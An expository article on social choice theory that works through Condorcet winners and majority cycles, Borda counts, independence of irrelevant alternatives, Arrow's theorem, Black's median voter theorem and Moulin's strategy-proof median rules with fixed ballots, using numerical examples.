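# Single-peaked preferences and Condorcet winners: when majority rule gives one answer, and what follows for aggregating human preferences

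## What is a Condorcet winner, and why might a group have none?

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Some groups have none, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member ranks the options consistently. For example, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The concept belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group, such as an electorate or a hiring committee, can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Much of the theory goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who both compared options two at a time but disagreed about what to do with the results.

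This cannot happen with only two options, and in that case there is a precise argument for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats both options alike (neutrality) and is positively responsive, which means that an option that wins or ties becomes the sole winner if it then rises in some voter's ranking. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) restates and extends this result.

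### Rankings, profiles and pairwise majorities

With three or more options, "what most people want" can mean several things. A ranking lists the options from best to worst. It is complete, so the voter can compare any two options, and transitive, so a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A profile is the list of every voter's ranking. Option x beats option y by pairwise majority if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x.

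The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a profile of 21 voters and four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Option C beats A by 13 votes to 8, because the groups of seven and six both put C above A. C also beats B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only six voters rank it first.

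Other voting rules produce different winners from the same rankings. Plurality rule elects the option with the most first places, which is A with eight. Yet 13 of the 21 voters rank A last, and A loses all its two-way votes. With four options, the Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for each last. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

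The Borda count, like Condorcet's method, can be calculated from pairwise contests. A voter who ranks B first among four options gives it three points, one for each option ranked below it, so an option's total is the sum of its votes in all its pairwise contests. B gets 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D. Condorcet's method considers only who wins each contest, but the Borda count also includes the size of each win, so B's unanimous victory over D outweighs its one-vote loss to C.

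Changing the number of points for each position does not remove the conflict. In one of Condorcet's examples, 81 voters rank three options, and A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A and B each have 11 last places, but B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first and 39 second. Any points system therefore puts B ahead if a first place earns more than a second, ties them if both earn the same, and puts A ahead only if a second place earns more than a first.

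A Condorcet winner can be strict or weak, depending on whether ties are allowed. Let n(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y. Option x is a strict Condorcet winner if n(x, y) > n(y, x) for every other option y. It is a weak Condorcet winner if n(x, y) ≥ n(y, x) for every other y, so it may tie but never loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "Condorcet winner" only for the strict kind, while *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) defines the term by the weak inequality. The two definitions agree when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options, because no pairwise vote can then tie.

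### The Condorcet paradox

In 1785 Condorcet showed that a profile may have no winner of either kind. The smallest example needs three voters and three options.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x beats y by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z by two to one. But voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so z beats x, also by two to one. Every option loses to some other option. This pattern, where x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, is called a majority cycle.

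No voter here has circular preferences. The cycle arises because a different pair of voters makes up each majority, so no voter has to agree with all three results. A larger electorate does not by itself prevent this, since the same cycle occurs among three million voters if a third of them hold each ranking. How often real groups come close to this pattern is an empirical question.

No anonymous and neutral way of counting these three rankings can produce a single winner. Suppose a rule picks x. Now rename the options, so that x becomes y, y becomes z and z becomes x. By neutrality, the winner is renamed too, so the rule must pick y. But the renamed profile contains the same three rankings, only held by different voters, so by anonymity the rule must still pick x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods gives a version of this argument for any electorate that splits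 evenly among the three rankings. The alternatives are to declare a tie, draw lots, or favour some voter or some option.

### A winner, a unique winner and a full ranking

Three properties of a profile are easily confused: that a Condorcet winner exists, that there is only one, and that the whole majority relation is transitive, meaning that the pairwise results form a single ranking from top to bottom.

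A group can have at most one strict Condorcet winner, because two strict winners would each have to beat the other. It can have more than one weak winner. For example, if two voters are choosing between x and y, and each prefers a different option, the options tie and both are weak winners.

Existence and transitivity are harder to keep apart, because with three options and no drawn contests they do coincide: three pairwise results either line up or form a cycle. From four options on, they separate. Add an option w to the paradox and let every voter rank it second:

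| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, w, y, z |
| 2 | y, w, z, x |
| 3 | z, w, x, y |

Now w beats x with the votes of 2 and 3, y with the votes of 1 and 3, and z with the votes of 1 and 2. It is a strict Condorcet winner, even though no voter ranks it first. But x still beats y, y still beats z, and z still beats x, so the group has a majority choice but no majority ranking. The cycle doesn't matter if the group only has to fill one post, but the paradox returns if w withdraws or the group also needs a second and third choice.

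Ties can break transitivity even without a cycle of outright victories. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) is equivalent to removing voter 1 from the original three. The remaining two voters split evenly on x against y and on y against z, but both prefer z to x. Options y and z are both weak winners. No ranking fits these results, because x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x loses to z.

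### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner when options that lose to it are added or removed. Under plurality rule and the Borda count, adding or removing a losing option can change the winner. Independence from losing options is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but two different conditions share that name.

In the version that Dasgupta and Maskin take from the mathematician John Nash, if x wins and losing options are then removed, x must still win when the votes stay the same. Dasgupta and Maskin test the common rules on 100 voters, of whom 47 rank the options x, y, z, w; 49 rank them y, z, x, w; and 4 rank them w, x, y, z. With the points counted as above, y wins the Borda count by 245 to 198 over x. (Dasgupta and Maskin award one point for a first place and let the lowest total win, which gives the same result.)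 If z, which was far behind, is removed, x wins by 147 to 145. Plurality rule has the same weakness. Option y leads x by 49 first places to 47, but if w is removed, its four voters go to x, which then wins by 51 to 49. Under pairwise majority, x beats y by 51 to 49 whichever other options are on the list.

Kenneth Arrow's version keeps the list of options fixed and compares two profiles. If every voter orders x and y the same way in both, the group must also order x and y the same way in both, however much opinions about other options have changed. The Borda count fails this condition too. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C, X, two rank them B, C, A, X, and two rank them C, A, B, X. The scores are 15 for A, 14 for B, 13 for C and 0 for X. If the second group then moves X above A, and the third moves X above both A and B, the scores for A, B and C become 11, 12 and 13. The collective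 order of those three options reverses, even though no voter has changed how they rank them relative to one another. Pairwise majority meets Arrow's condition because it compares two options using only how voters order those two.

Some of the confusion between the two versions goes back to Arrow, who motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theorem points out that nobody's preferences change in this example. The list of options gets shorter, which is the situation Nash's version covers. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow mixed up the two conditions.

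People also disagree about whether a good rule should satisfy IIA. Dasgupta and Maskin defend Nash's version because they think candidates with no chance should not affect the outcome, and because it is closely connected with removing the incentive to vote strategically. Gerry Mackie, a critic of Arrow's version, objects to the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, Arrow's condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and his place in a voter's ranking might be informative. Mackie has a point about the word, but his objection is about what information a rule should use and doesn't affect the mathematics.

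Horan and colleagues extend May's theorem beyond two options. They show that, where a strict Condorcet winner exists, choosing it is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda each defended a particular procedure. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), introduced the more general approach of starting from the conditions a procedure ought to meet and asking which procedures meet them. The standard version now has five conditions. The procedure must work for any profile. It must always produce a group ranking, which may have ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. The group's order of two options must depend only on how voters order those two. There must be no dictator, meaning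 a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows. Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority's only failing is that it produces a cycle instead of a ranking for some profiles. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow later defended the requirement that a group have a ranking by arguing that, without one, the outcome can depend on the path the group takes to reach it. In the paradox, if the three voters settle x against y first, x wins and then loses to z. If they start with y against z, the final winner is x, and if they start with z against x, it is y, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the result. Relaxing the requirement modestly does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict group preference must be transitive but group indifference need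 not be, all the procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group follows the oligarchy's members when they agree, and each of them can block any strict group preference that goes against their own.

Arrow's theorem requires the procedure to work for any profile. This means it assumes an unrestricted domain, where a domain is the set of rankings that voters are allowed, or assumed, to have. With three voters and three options, and ties allowed, each voter has 13 possible rankings, so the procedure must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because someone who designs a procedure without knowing what people want has to prepare for anything. He accepted that the condition is too strong when something about people's preferences is known in advance. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own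 slice, the procedure doesn't need to handle rankings in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

Dasgupta and Maskin consider Arrow's impossibility theorem too pessimistic because some preferences are very unlikely in practice. The theorem does depend on the assumption that voters can have any combination of rankings, as a simple case shows. Suppose that in a committee of three, two members always have the same ranking, though which two may vary. Pairwise majority then returns their shared ranking, so it never cycles. It also meets Arrow's remaining conditions, provided that each member sometimes disagrees with the other two.

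That committee avoids the paradox because a majority of its members agree about everything, which is a strong assumption. A more useful restriction would rule out cycles while still letting people disagree about which option is best. The economist Duncan Black described one such restriction, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. All voters see the options in the same left-to-right order, and each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

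## Why do single-peaked preferences guarantee a majority winner?

Duncan Black rediscovered majority cycles in the 1940s and wanted a way to avoid them, according to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, a chapter on the history of the idea. He thought preferences would often be single-peaked when a committee had to choose a number, such as the school-leaving age. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of an income tax. It would be odd if a politician whose favourite rate is 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third. Single-peakedness excludes such rankings, which is enough to guarantee a majority winner.

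### What voters have to share

An axis is a left-to-right order of the options. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, whenever y lies between x and z, the voter does not rank y below both. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. The politician's ranking is not single-peaked on the axis of tax rates because 40% lies between 20% and 70% but is ranked below both, a pattern called a valley.

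A voter's ranking has no valleys exactly when it has a single peak. Suppose first that it has no valleys, the voter's favourite is p, and y lies between p and z. The voter prefers p to y, so y must rank above z, or it would be a valley. The voter therefore likes options less with every step away from p. Conversely, suppose the voter likes options less with every step away from the peak on either side, and y lies between x and z. At least one of x and z is then further from the peak than y in the same direction, so the voter ranks it below y, and y is not a valley.

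Voters must share the axis but little else. Their peaks can be anywhere on it, and their liking for options can fall quickly or slowly away from the peak, or faster on one side than the other. The definition also doesn't restrict how a voter ranks an option to the left of the peak against one to the right. A voter whose peak is 40 must prefer 70 to 90 and 20 to 10, but may rank 90 above 20, even though 90 is further from 40. Two voters can even have exactly opposite rankings, if one always prefers the option further left and the other always prefers the option further right.

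The three voters in the Condorcet paradox have no such axis. Each of x, y and z is some voter's last choice, so whichever option is in the middle, one voter ranks it below the options on both sides, which single-peaked preferences don't allow.

### Black's theorem

Black proved in 1948 that if a committee has an odd number of members, n, and their preferences are all single-peaked on the same axis, the median peak beats every other option by pairwise majority. The median peak is number (n + 1)/2 in a left-to-right list of the members' peaks, where each peak appears once for every member who holds it.

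Let c be the median peak and a be any option to its left. Every member whose peak is at c or to its right prefers c to a, because c is either their favourite or lies between a and their favourite. These members include the median member and everyone later in the list, so there are at least (n + 1)/2 of them. That is more than half the committee, so c beats a.

The same reasoning applies to any option b to the right of c. Every member whose peak is at c or to its left prefers c to b. There are at least (n + 1)/2 such members, since they include the median member and everyone earlier in the list. So c beats every other option and is the strict Condorcet winner.

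For example, suppose five members are choosing a budget and their peaks are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, so the median peak is 40. The table shows how each member, identified by their peak, votes between 40 and each of the other four figures.

| Rival to 40 | Members who must prefer 40 | Members who must prefer the rival | Members who could vote either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40, 70, 90 | 10 | 20 |
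| 20 | 40, 70, 90 | 10, 20 | none |
| 70 | 10, 20, 40 | 70, 90 | none |
| 90 | 10, 20, 40 | 90 | 70 |

In every contest, 40 has three certain votes out of five, so the uncertain votes cannot change the result and the peaks alone determine the winner.

This result is known as the median voter theorem, because the winner is the favourite of the middle voter when voters are ordered by their peaks. That favourite can lie anywhere on the axis. If three of the five members wanted 10, then 10 would win. The average of the five peaks is 46, which loses to 40 by three votes to two. If the member at 90 asked for 500 instead, the average would rise to 128, but the median would stay at 40, so that member would gain nothing by exaggerating.

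The peaks determine the winner but not always the runner-up. In a vote between 20 and 70, the members at 10 and 20 vote for 20, and the members at 70 and 90 vote for 70. The member at 40 has the deciding vote and could prefer either.

### Why there are no cycles below the winner

A Condorcet winner can exist even when the options it beats form a cycle. Single-peakedness also rules out such cycles if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict (nobody is indifferent between two options).

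Under those conditions no pairwise vote can tie, so the majority relation can fail to be transitive only if three options form a cycle. Suppose three options do, and let y be the one that lies between the other two on the axis. Every option in a cycle loses to one of the others, so y loses to some option x, and x loses to the remaining option z. More than half of the voters therefore prefer x to y, and more than half prefer z to x. These two majorities must share at least one voter, who ranks z first, x second and y last. But y lies between x and z, and a single-peaked ranking cannot put the middle option last, so no such cycle can exist.

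Elkind and colleagues also give a proof that builds the group's ranking from the top. Removing an option cannot create a valley, so if the winner drops out, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked. Black's theorem then gives a new winner, which takes second place in the group's ranking, and so on down the list. They illustrate this with three voters whose rankings are single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, D:

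| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, B, A, D |

The peaks are A, B and C, so B, the median peak, wins. Without B, the favourites are A, C and C, so C comes second. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to D, so A comes third. The group's ranking is therefore B, C, A, D, which none of the three voters shares. Removing an option can change which voter is in the middle, so the first median voter's second choice need not be the group's second choice. The group's ranking is still single-peaked on the same axis, and Elkind and colleagues prove that this always happens when the number of voters is odd.

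Single-peaked preferences give a way around Arrow's theorem. If an odd number of voters, at least three, have strict rankings that are single-peaked on a fixed axis, pairwise majority always produces a group ranking and meets all of Arrow's other conditions except the requirement to handle every profile. *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* (Puppe, 2016) points out that if voters may be indifferent between options, the group's ties can fail to be transitive even when the number of voters is odd.

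### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters there is still a winner, but it may be only a weak one, which never loses but can tie, and there may be several. Suppose four members have peaks at 10, 20, 60 and 70, and any whole number may be proposed. Although 40 is nobody's favourite, it gets the votes of the members at 60 and 70 against any lower number, and the votes of the members at 10 and 20 against any higher one. It always has at least two of the four votes, so it never loses.

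The same is true of every option from 20 to 60. Any two of them tie, because the two members with low peaks prefer the lower figure and the two with high peaks prefer the higher one. Any option below 20 loses to 20, and any option above 60 loses to 60, by at least three votes to one. In general, the weak winners are all the options from one middle peak to the other, so there is only one winner if the two middle peaks coincide.

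Majority results can also fail to be fully transitive. Suppose the member at 20 prefers 10 to 60. Then 10 ties with 60, and 60 ties with 20, yet 20 beats 10 by three to one, so no ranking fits these results. But Elkind and colleagues note that outright majority victories remain transitive for any single-peaked profile, so these failures always involve a tie.

A tie-break can restore a unique winner. Black left the decision to a chair, according to *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of seminar slides on his paper. If the chair has a single-peaked ranking on the same axis and casts a fifth vote, the number of voters is odd and the theorem applies again. The chair can move the result only within the range between the two middle peaks, so a chair whose peak is 45 gets 45, but one whose peak is 5 gets 20. A fixed convention, such as always choosing the lower of the two middle peaks, also produces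 a single winner.

The other solution is to assume a population so large that the chance of an exact tie is negligible. Several options can be weak winners only if exactly half of the voters have peaks on each side of a gap. If each voter is independently equally likely to be on either side, the chance of an exact split is 37.5% with four voters but only about 0.08% with a million.

Even in a large population, though, a small share of voters can move the winner a long way when opinion is polarised. If 501 of every 1,000 voters have their peak at 20 and the other 499 at 60, the unique winner is 20. If two of those 501 move their peaks to 60, the unique winner becomes 60.

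### How strong the assumption is

Single-peakedness excludes most possible rankings when there are more than a few options. We can count the rankings that fit a given axis by filling in each ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, because any other option lies between two that the voter prefers. Removing that option leaves a shorter axis, so the second-to-last place must also go to one of two ends. Every place except the first offers two choices, which gives 2^(m−1) rankings for m options. Walsh (2015) observes in *Generating Single Peaked Votes* that half of these rankings end with the leftmost option and half with the rightmost.

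| Options | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

These shares are for one voter, but the theorem requires every voter's ranking to fit the same axis. If five voters each picked one of the 120 rankings of five options at random, the chance that all five would fit a given axis is about 1 in 24,000. The chance is higher if the axis can be chosen to suit the votes, and *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) puts it between 0.016% and 0.26%. With three options, it is 38% for five voters and 5% for ten.

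Real voters do not choose rankings at random, so these figures do not estimate how often real groups have single-peaked preferences. But they make chance a poor explanation when even a small real group has such preferences.

General similarity between voters is not enough to produce single-peaked preferences either, unless it is extreme. Lackner and Lackner study a model in which voters' rankings cluster around a common reference ranking. Each pair of options that a voter orders differently from the reference multiplies the probability of that voter's ranking by a number φ between 0 and 1. When φ is 0.05, which means near-unanimity, the rankings of 50 voters over five options are single-peaked at least 49% of the time. But the estimates of φ they cite from real data range from 0.7 to almost 1, which makes single-peakedness very unlikely in this model. Assuming single-peakedness therefore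 needs a specific justification, such as a quantity or political spectrum along which everyone places the options in the same order. Puppe describes the empirical evidence for single-peakedness as mixed.

Avoiding cycles doesn't require an assumption as strong as single-peakedness. Puppe notes that for five options, an odd number of voters can never produce a cycle if all their rankings come from a certain set of 20, whereas a single-peaked axis allows 16.

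### Testing whether any axis fits

Sometimes the rankings are known but the axis isn't. One can then look for an axis by working from the outside in, since only the two ends of an axis can be anybody's last choice. If three or more options are each ranked last by some voter, no axis exists. Otherwise, put the last-ranked options at the ends, remove them from the rankings and repeat, checking that each new placement creates no valley with the options already in place. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind whose running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of options. One of their examples has these rankings:

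| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, D, B, C, A |
| 2 | E, D, C, B, A |
| 3 | D, E, C, A, B |

A and B are the only last choices, so they go at the two ends. Of the remaining options, everyone ranks C lowest, so C must stand next to either A or B. If C stood next to B, it would lie between E and B, and voter 1 prefers both to C. So C goes next to A. D and E can then go in either order, which gives two axes and their mirror images: A, C, D, E, B and A, C, E, D, B.

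Single-peakedness can also be tested without reference to an axis. Lackner and Lackner cite a theorem by Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer that a profile is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of two patterns. The first is three options, each of which some voter ranks below the other two. The second involves four options and two voters: one ranks A above B above C, the other ranks C above B above A, and both prefer D to B. No axis fits the second pattern. B would have to lie between A and C, since A or C in the middle would be a valley for one of the voters. If D is on C's side of B, then B is a valley for the first voter, who prefers both A and D to it. If D is on A's side, B is a valley for the second voter, who prefers both C and D to it.

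The 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fails this test. Among A, B and C, three voters rank C lowest, five rank B lowest and thirteen rank A lowest, so no axis makes the profile single-peaked. C is still the Condorcet winner, so single-peakedness, though sufficient for a majority winner, is not necessary.

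## What did Moulin show about medians, misreporting and ties?

When preferences are single-peaked, the majority winner is the median peak, but a group has to ask its members for their peaks, and they may not answer honestly. In a 1980 paper, the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that give nobody a reason to lie, treat voters alike and never pass over an option that everyone prefers. In a 1984 paper, he derived the same rules from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and worked out how far they still apply when voters are indifferent between some options.

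### Averages and medians

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Taking the average is not strategy-proof. Suppose three committee members must choose a budget between 0 and 100, and their peaks are 20, 40 and 90. If they all report honestly, the average is 50. But the member at 40 can bring it down to 40 by reporting 10. If the other two exaggerate by reporting 0 and 100, the member at 40 does best by reporting 20. The average is then 40, and no member can do better by changing only their own report, even though all three reports are false.

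The median of the honest reports is also 40, and here nobody gains by lying. The member at 20 can change the result only by reporting a figure above 40, and the member at 90 only by reporting one below 40. Either lie would move the budget further from what that member wants. The member at 40 already has their favourite.

A more general argument starts with the outcomes one voter can produce while the other reports stay the same. With the others at 40 and 90, the member at 20 can produce only budgets from 40 to 90. The median rule picks the budget in that interval closest to the member's report. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves that a single-peaked voter's best option in an interval is the median of their peak and the interval's two ends. An honest report therefore gets the voter the best outcome they can reach, whatever the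 others report.

Voters whose preferences are not single-peaked may still gain by lying. For example, the politician whose favourite tax rate is 20% ranks 70% second and 40% third. If the other two voters report 40% and 70%, an honest report of 20% makes the median 40%, but a report of 70% makes it 70%, which the politician prefers.

Groups of voters can't manipulate the median either. Elkind and colleagues note that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof, even against groups, on the set of all profiles that have one. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner, and a group of voters who all prefer y to x misreport their rankings to make y win. They were already voting for y over x, so lying can't gain y any votes against x, and y still loses to x. This reasoning doesn't cover lies that leave no Condorcet winner, because the rule must then choose a winner some other way. Having voters report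 only their peaks on an axis avoids that problem, since every list of reported peaks has a median.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may have any ranking and more than two options can win, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) explain in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* that the only ways to escape this result are to allow at most two possible outcomes or to restrict which preferences voters may have.

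### Medians with fixed ballots

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules under which voters with single-peaked preferences report only their peaks. He proved that such a rule is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof if and only if it chooses the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots. A fixed ballot, or phantom voter, is a constant vote that the rule adds to the real ones. A rule is efficient if it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. With single-peaked preferences, this means the result always lies between the lowest and highest peaks.

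The total number of ballots, 2n − 1, is always odd, so there is exactly one median even when the number of real voters is even. For the committee with peaks at 20, 40 and 90, the rule needs two fixed ballots. The table shows four ways to choose them.

| Fixed ballots | All five votes in order | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 20, **40**, 90, 100 | 40 | The fixed ballots cancel out, which leaves the plain median |
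| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, **20**, 40, 90 | 20 | The lowest peak always wins |
| 100 and 100 | 20, 40, **90**, 100, 100 | 90 | The highest peak always wins |
| 50 and 50 | 20, 40, **50**, 50, 90 | 50 | The budget is 50 unless all three peaks are on the same side of it |

Only the plain median always selects the Condorcet winner. The other three results in the table (20, 90 and 50) each lose to 40 by two votes to one.

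The fixed ballots determine how many voters it takes to move the result past each point on the axis. With three voters and two fixed ballots, the budget reaches a given level only if at least three of the five ballots are at that level or above. If both fixed ballots are at 0, raising the budget takes all three voters, so any one of them can hold it down. If both are at 100, one voter is enough to raise it. If both are at 50, one voter can raise the budget as far as 50, but raising it further takes all three.

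The last of these rules might suit a group that wants to keep an existing policy unless everyone wants to change it in the same direction. If the three peaks were 60, 70 and 90, the budget would rise from 50 to 60, the smallest increase any member wanted.

In general, the number of voters needed to raise the result to a given level is n minus the number of fixed ballots at or above that level. For example, a group of nine voters with six fixed ballots at 0 and two at 100 needs a supermajority of seven voters to raise the budget.

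The proof that no other rules qualify is short for two voters. If one voter's report is fixed, the results that the other can bring about must form an interval. If there were a gap, two people with the same peak inside it could prefer opposite ends. A rule that uses only peaks has to give them the same result, so one of them would gain by lying. Strategy-proofness then requires the rule to give each voter the best point in their interval.

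Now let f be the result when one voter reports 0 and the other reports 100. If one voter reports 100, the other can get any result from f, by reporting 0, to 100, by reporting 100. (Efficiency guarantees a result of 100 when both report it.) If one voter reports 0, the other can get any result from 0 to f. So when one voter reports y, the other gets the lower of y and f by reporting 0, and the higher by reporting 100. These two results are the ends of the second voter's interval. If that voter's peak is x, the best point in the interval is the median of x, y and f, so f is the fixed ballot.

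In larger groups, the lowest fixed ballot is likewise the result when one voter wants 100 and everyone else wants 0, the next lowest is the result when two voters want 100, and so on.

Weymark describes what happens when a rule doesn't have to meet all of Moulin's conditions. If it need not be efficient, it can have n + 1 fixed ballots for n voters. Three voters with four fixed ballots at 30 always get 30, even if they all want 60. That rule is strategy-proof only because no voter can change the result. Extra ballots can also be useful for setting limits. Two at 30 and two at 60 keep the budget within that range and otherwise give the voters' median. If the rule need not be anonymous, it has a separate parameter for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of voters, and dictatorship becomes possible. Weymark also proves that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences depends only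 on voters' peaks, so this doesn't have to be assumed separately.

The theorem requires everyone to have a peak. But some residents want a new dog park close to home, while others want it as far away as possible. Those in the second group have single-dipped preferences, meaning that one location is worst and others get better with distance from it. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues cite proofs that if every resident may have any single-peaked or single-dipped preference, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns. They avoid it by assuming that the planner knows which kind each resident has. Every strategy-proof rule then works in two steps. It first uses the reported peaks to narrow the choice to at most two neighbouring locations. If two remain, it uses the reported dips to choose between them.

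Moulin concluded that on a single-peaked axis it makes little sense to object to Condorcet's procedure or its variants. If a procedure must be anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof, the theorem rules out all others, including taking the average. But the variants differ so much that one lets any member hold the budget down and another lets any member push it up. The theorem is therefore a better argument for medians in general than for majority rule.

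### The same rules from independence of irrelevant alternatives

Moulin's *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences* (1984) derives the same family of rules from Nash's and Arrow's versions of IIA. Moulin calls the median of the peaks and the fixed ballots a "generalized Condorcet winner". It would be the Condorcet winner if the fixed ballots came from real voters with single-peaked preferences.

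To apply both versions of IIA, we need to know what a rule chooses from any shorter stretch of the axis. We also have to adapt Arrow's version, because these rules produce a winner instead of a ranking. In the adapted version, the choice may depend only on how voters rank the available options.

The average cannot meet both requirements. With peaks at 20, 40 and 90, it chooses 50. Suppose a new law limits the budget to between 30 and 70. The members' favourite permitted budgets are now 30, 40 and 70, which average about 47. The result has changed although 50 is still available, which violates Nash's version. The committee could keep 50 by averaging the original peaks, but then the result would depend on opinions about forbidden budgets, which violates Arrow's version.

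Medians avoid this dilemma. The median of 30, 40 and 70 is still 40, and with two fixed ballots at 50 the result is still 50. Shortening the axis moves the outer votes inwards without changing their order, so the middle vote moves only if it was outside the new limits. Without anonymity and efficiency, other rules also satisfy IIA. Letting one voter choose from every list satisfies both versions of IIA, and so does always taking the available budget closest to 30.

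People who expect honest answers may not care about strategy-proofness, but they might still want a rule whose result doesn't change when a law removes losing options. For them, the 1984 theorem is the more relevant argument for medians.

Another theorem in the paper covers how the fixed ballots may be chosen when the number of voters varies. A committee that gains a member also needs another fixed ballot, and its position can matter. Suppose a committee with fixed ballots at 0 and 100 grows to four members, with peaks at 10, 20, 60 and 70. The result is 20 if the new ballot is at 0, 60 if it is at 100, and 45 if it is at 45. The new ballot breaks the tie between the two members with lower peaks and the two with higher peaks, as a chair's casting vote would.

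The influence of a fixed ballot also depends on how many other fixed ballots there are and where they lie. Two fixed ballots at 50 let any member of a committee of three block a budget above 50. In a group of 101 voters with 100 fixed ballots, two at 50 hardly matter if the other 98 are split evenly between 0 and 100, because raising the budget above 50 then takes 52 votes instead of the 51 needed for a simple majority. But if all 100 fixed ballots are at 50, any single voter can block the increase.

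### Why choose the plain median?

Neither of Moulin's two derivations selects a particular set of fixed ballots. Requiring neutrality between the options is one way to arrive at the plain median. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, propose another, for an odd number of voters with strict rankings. They start from the fact that a planner who knows only the peaks doesn't know how voters rank the other options, so an option that looks like a reasonable compromise may lose a majority vote to one the planner rejected.

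Their rules may choose several options at once. The main condition, peak-robustness, requires a rule that chooses one option to also choose any other option that could beat it under some single-peaked rankings with the reported peaks. Suppose five members have peaks at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and any budget from 0 to 100 is possible. If the rule chose 20, it would also have to choose 95, because the members at 40, 70 and 90 might all prefer 95 to 20. But everyone prefers 90 to 95, so choosing 95 would violate efficiency. The same kind of argument excludes every budget except 40, which never loses however the members rank the rest.

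This argument works only if some possible budgets lie beyond the outermost peaks. If the lowest peak were 0 and the highest were 100, a rule could meet both conditions by choosing every possible budget. Nakada and Yoshimura prevent this by adding tail-invariance, which requires that changes in the most extreme peaks not affect the result if the middle of the profile stays the same. They prove that only the plain median is efficient, peak-robust and tail-invariant.

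They also consider a weaker form of peak-robustness, which applies only if the chosen option would lose under every set of rankings that fits the peaks. Combined with efficiency, anonymity and two further conditions, it leads to rules that choose a central range of options. With the five peaks above, such a rule might choose everything from 20 to 70. None of these conditions concerns lying, so preventing manipulation isn't the only reason to use the plain median.

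### Ties at the top and ties elsewhere

So far each voter has had exactly one favourite, but a committee member might be equally happy with any budget from 30 to 50. Single-plateau preferences allow this. A voter may have several adjacent options tied for best and, on each side of this plateau, likes options less the further they are from it.

Ties of this kind never produce a majority cycle. Suppose a, b and c lie in that order on the axis, and a voter with single-plateau preferences prefers c to a. The plateau must then lie to the right of a, because otherwise a would be at least as good as c. If b is on the plateau, or between a and the plateau, the voter prefers b to a. If b is to the right of the plateau, it is closer to the plateau than c is, so the voter prefers b to c and therefore to a. So any such voter who prefers c to a also prefers b to a.

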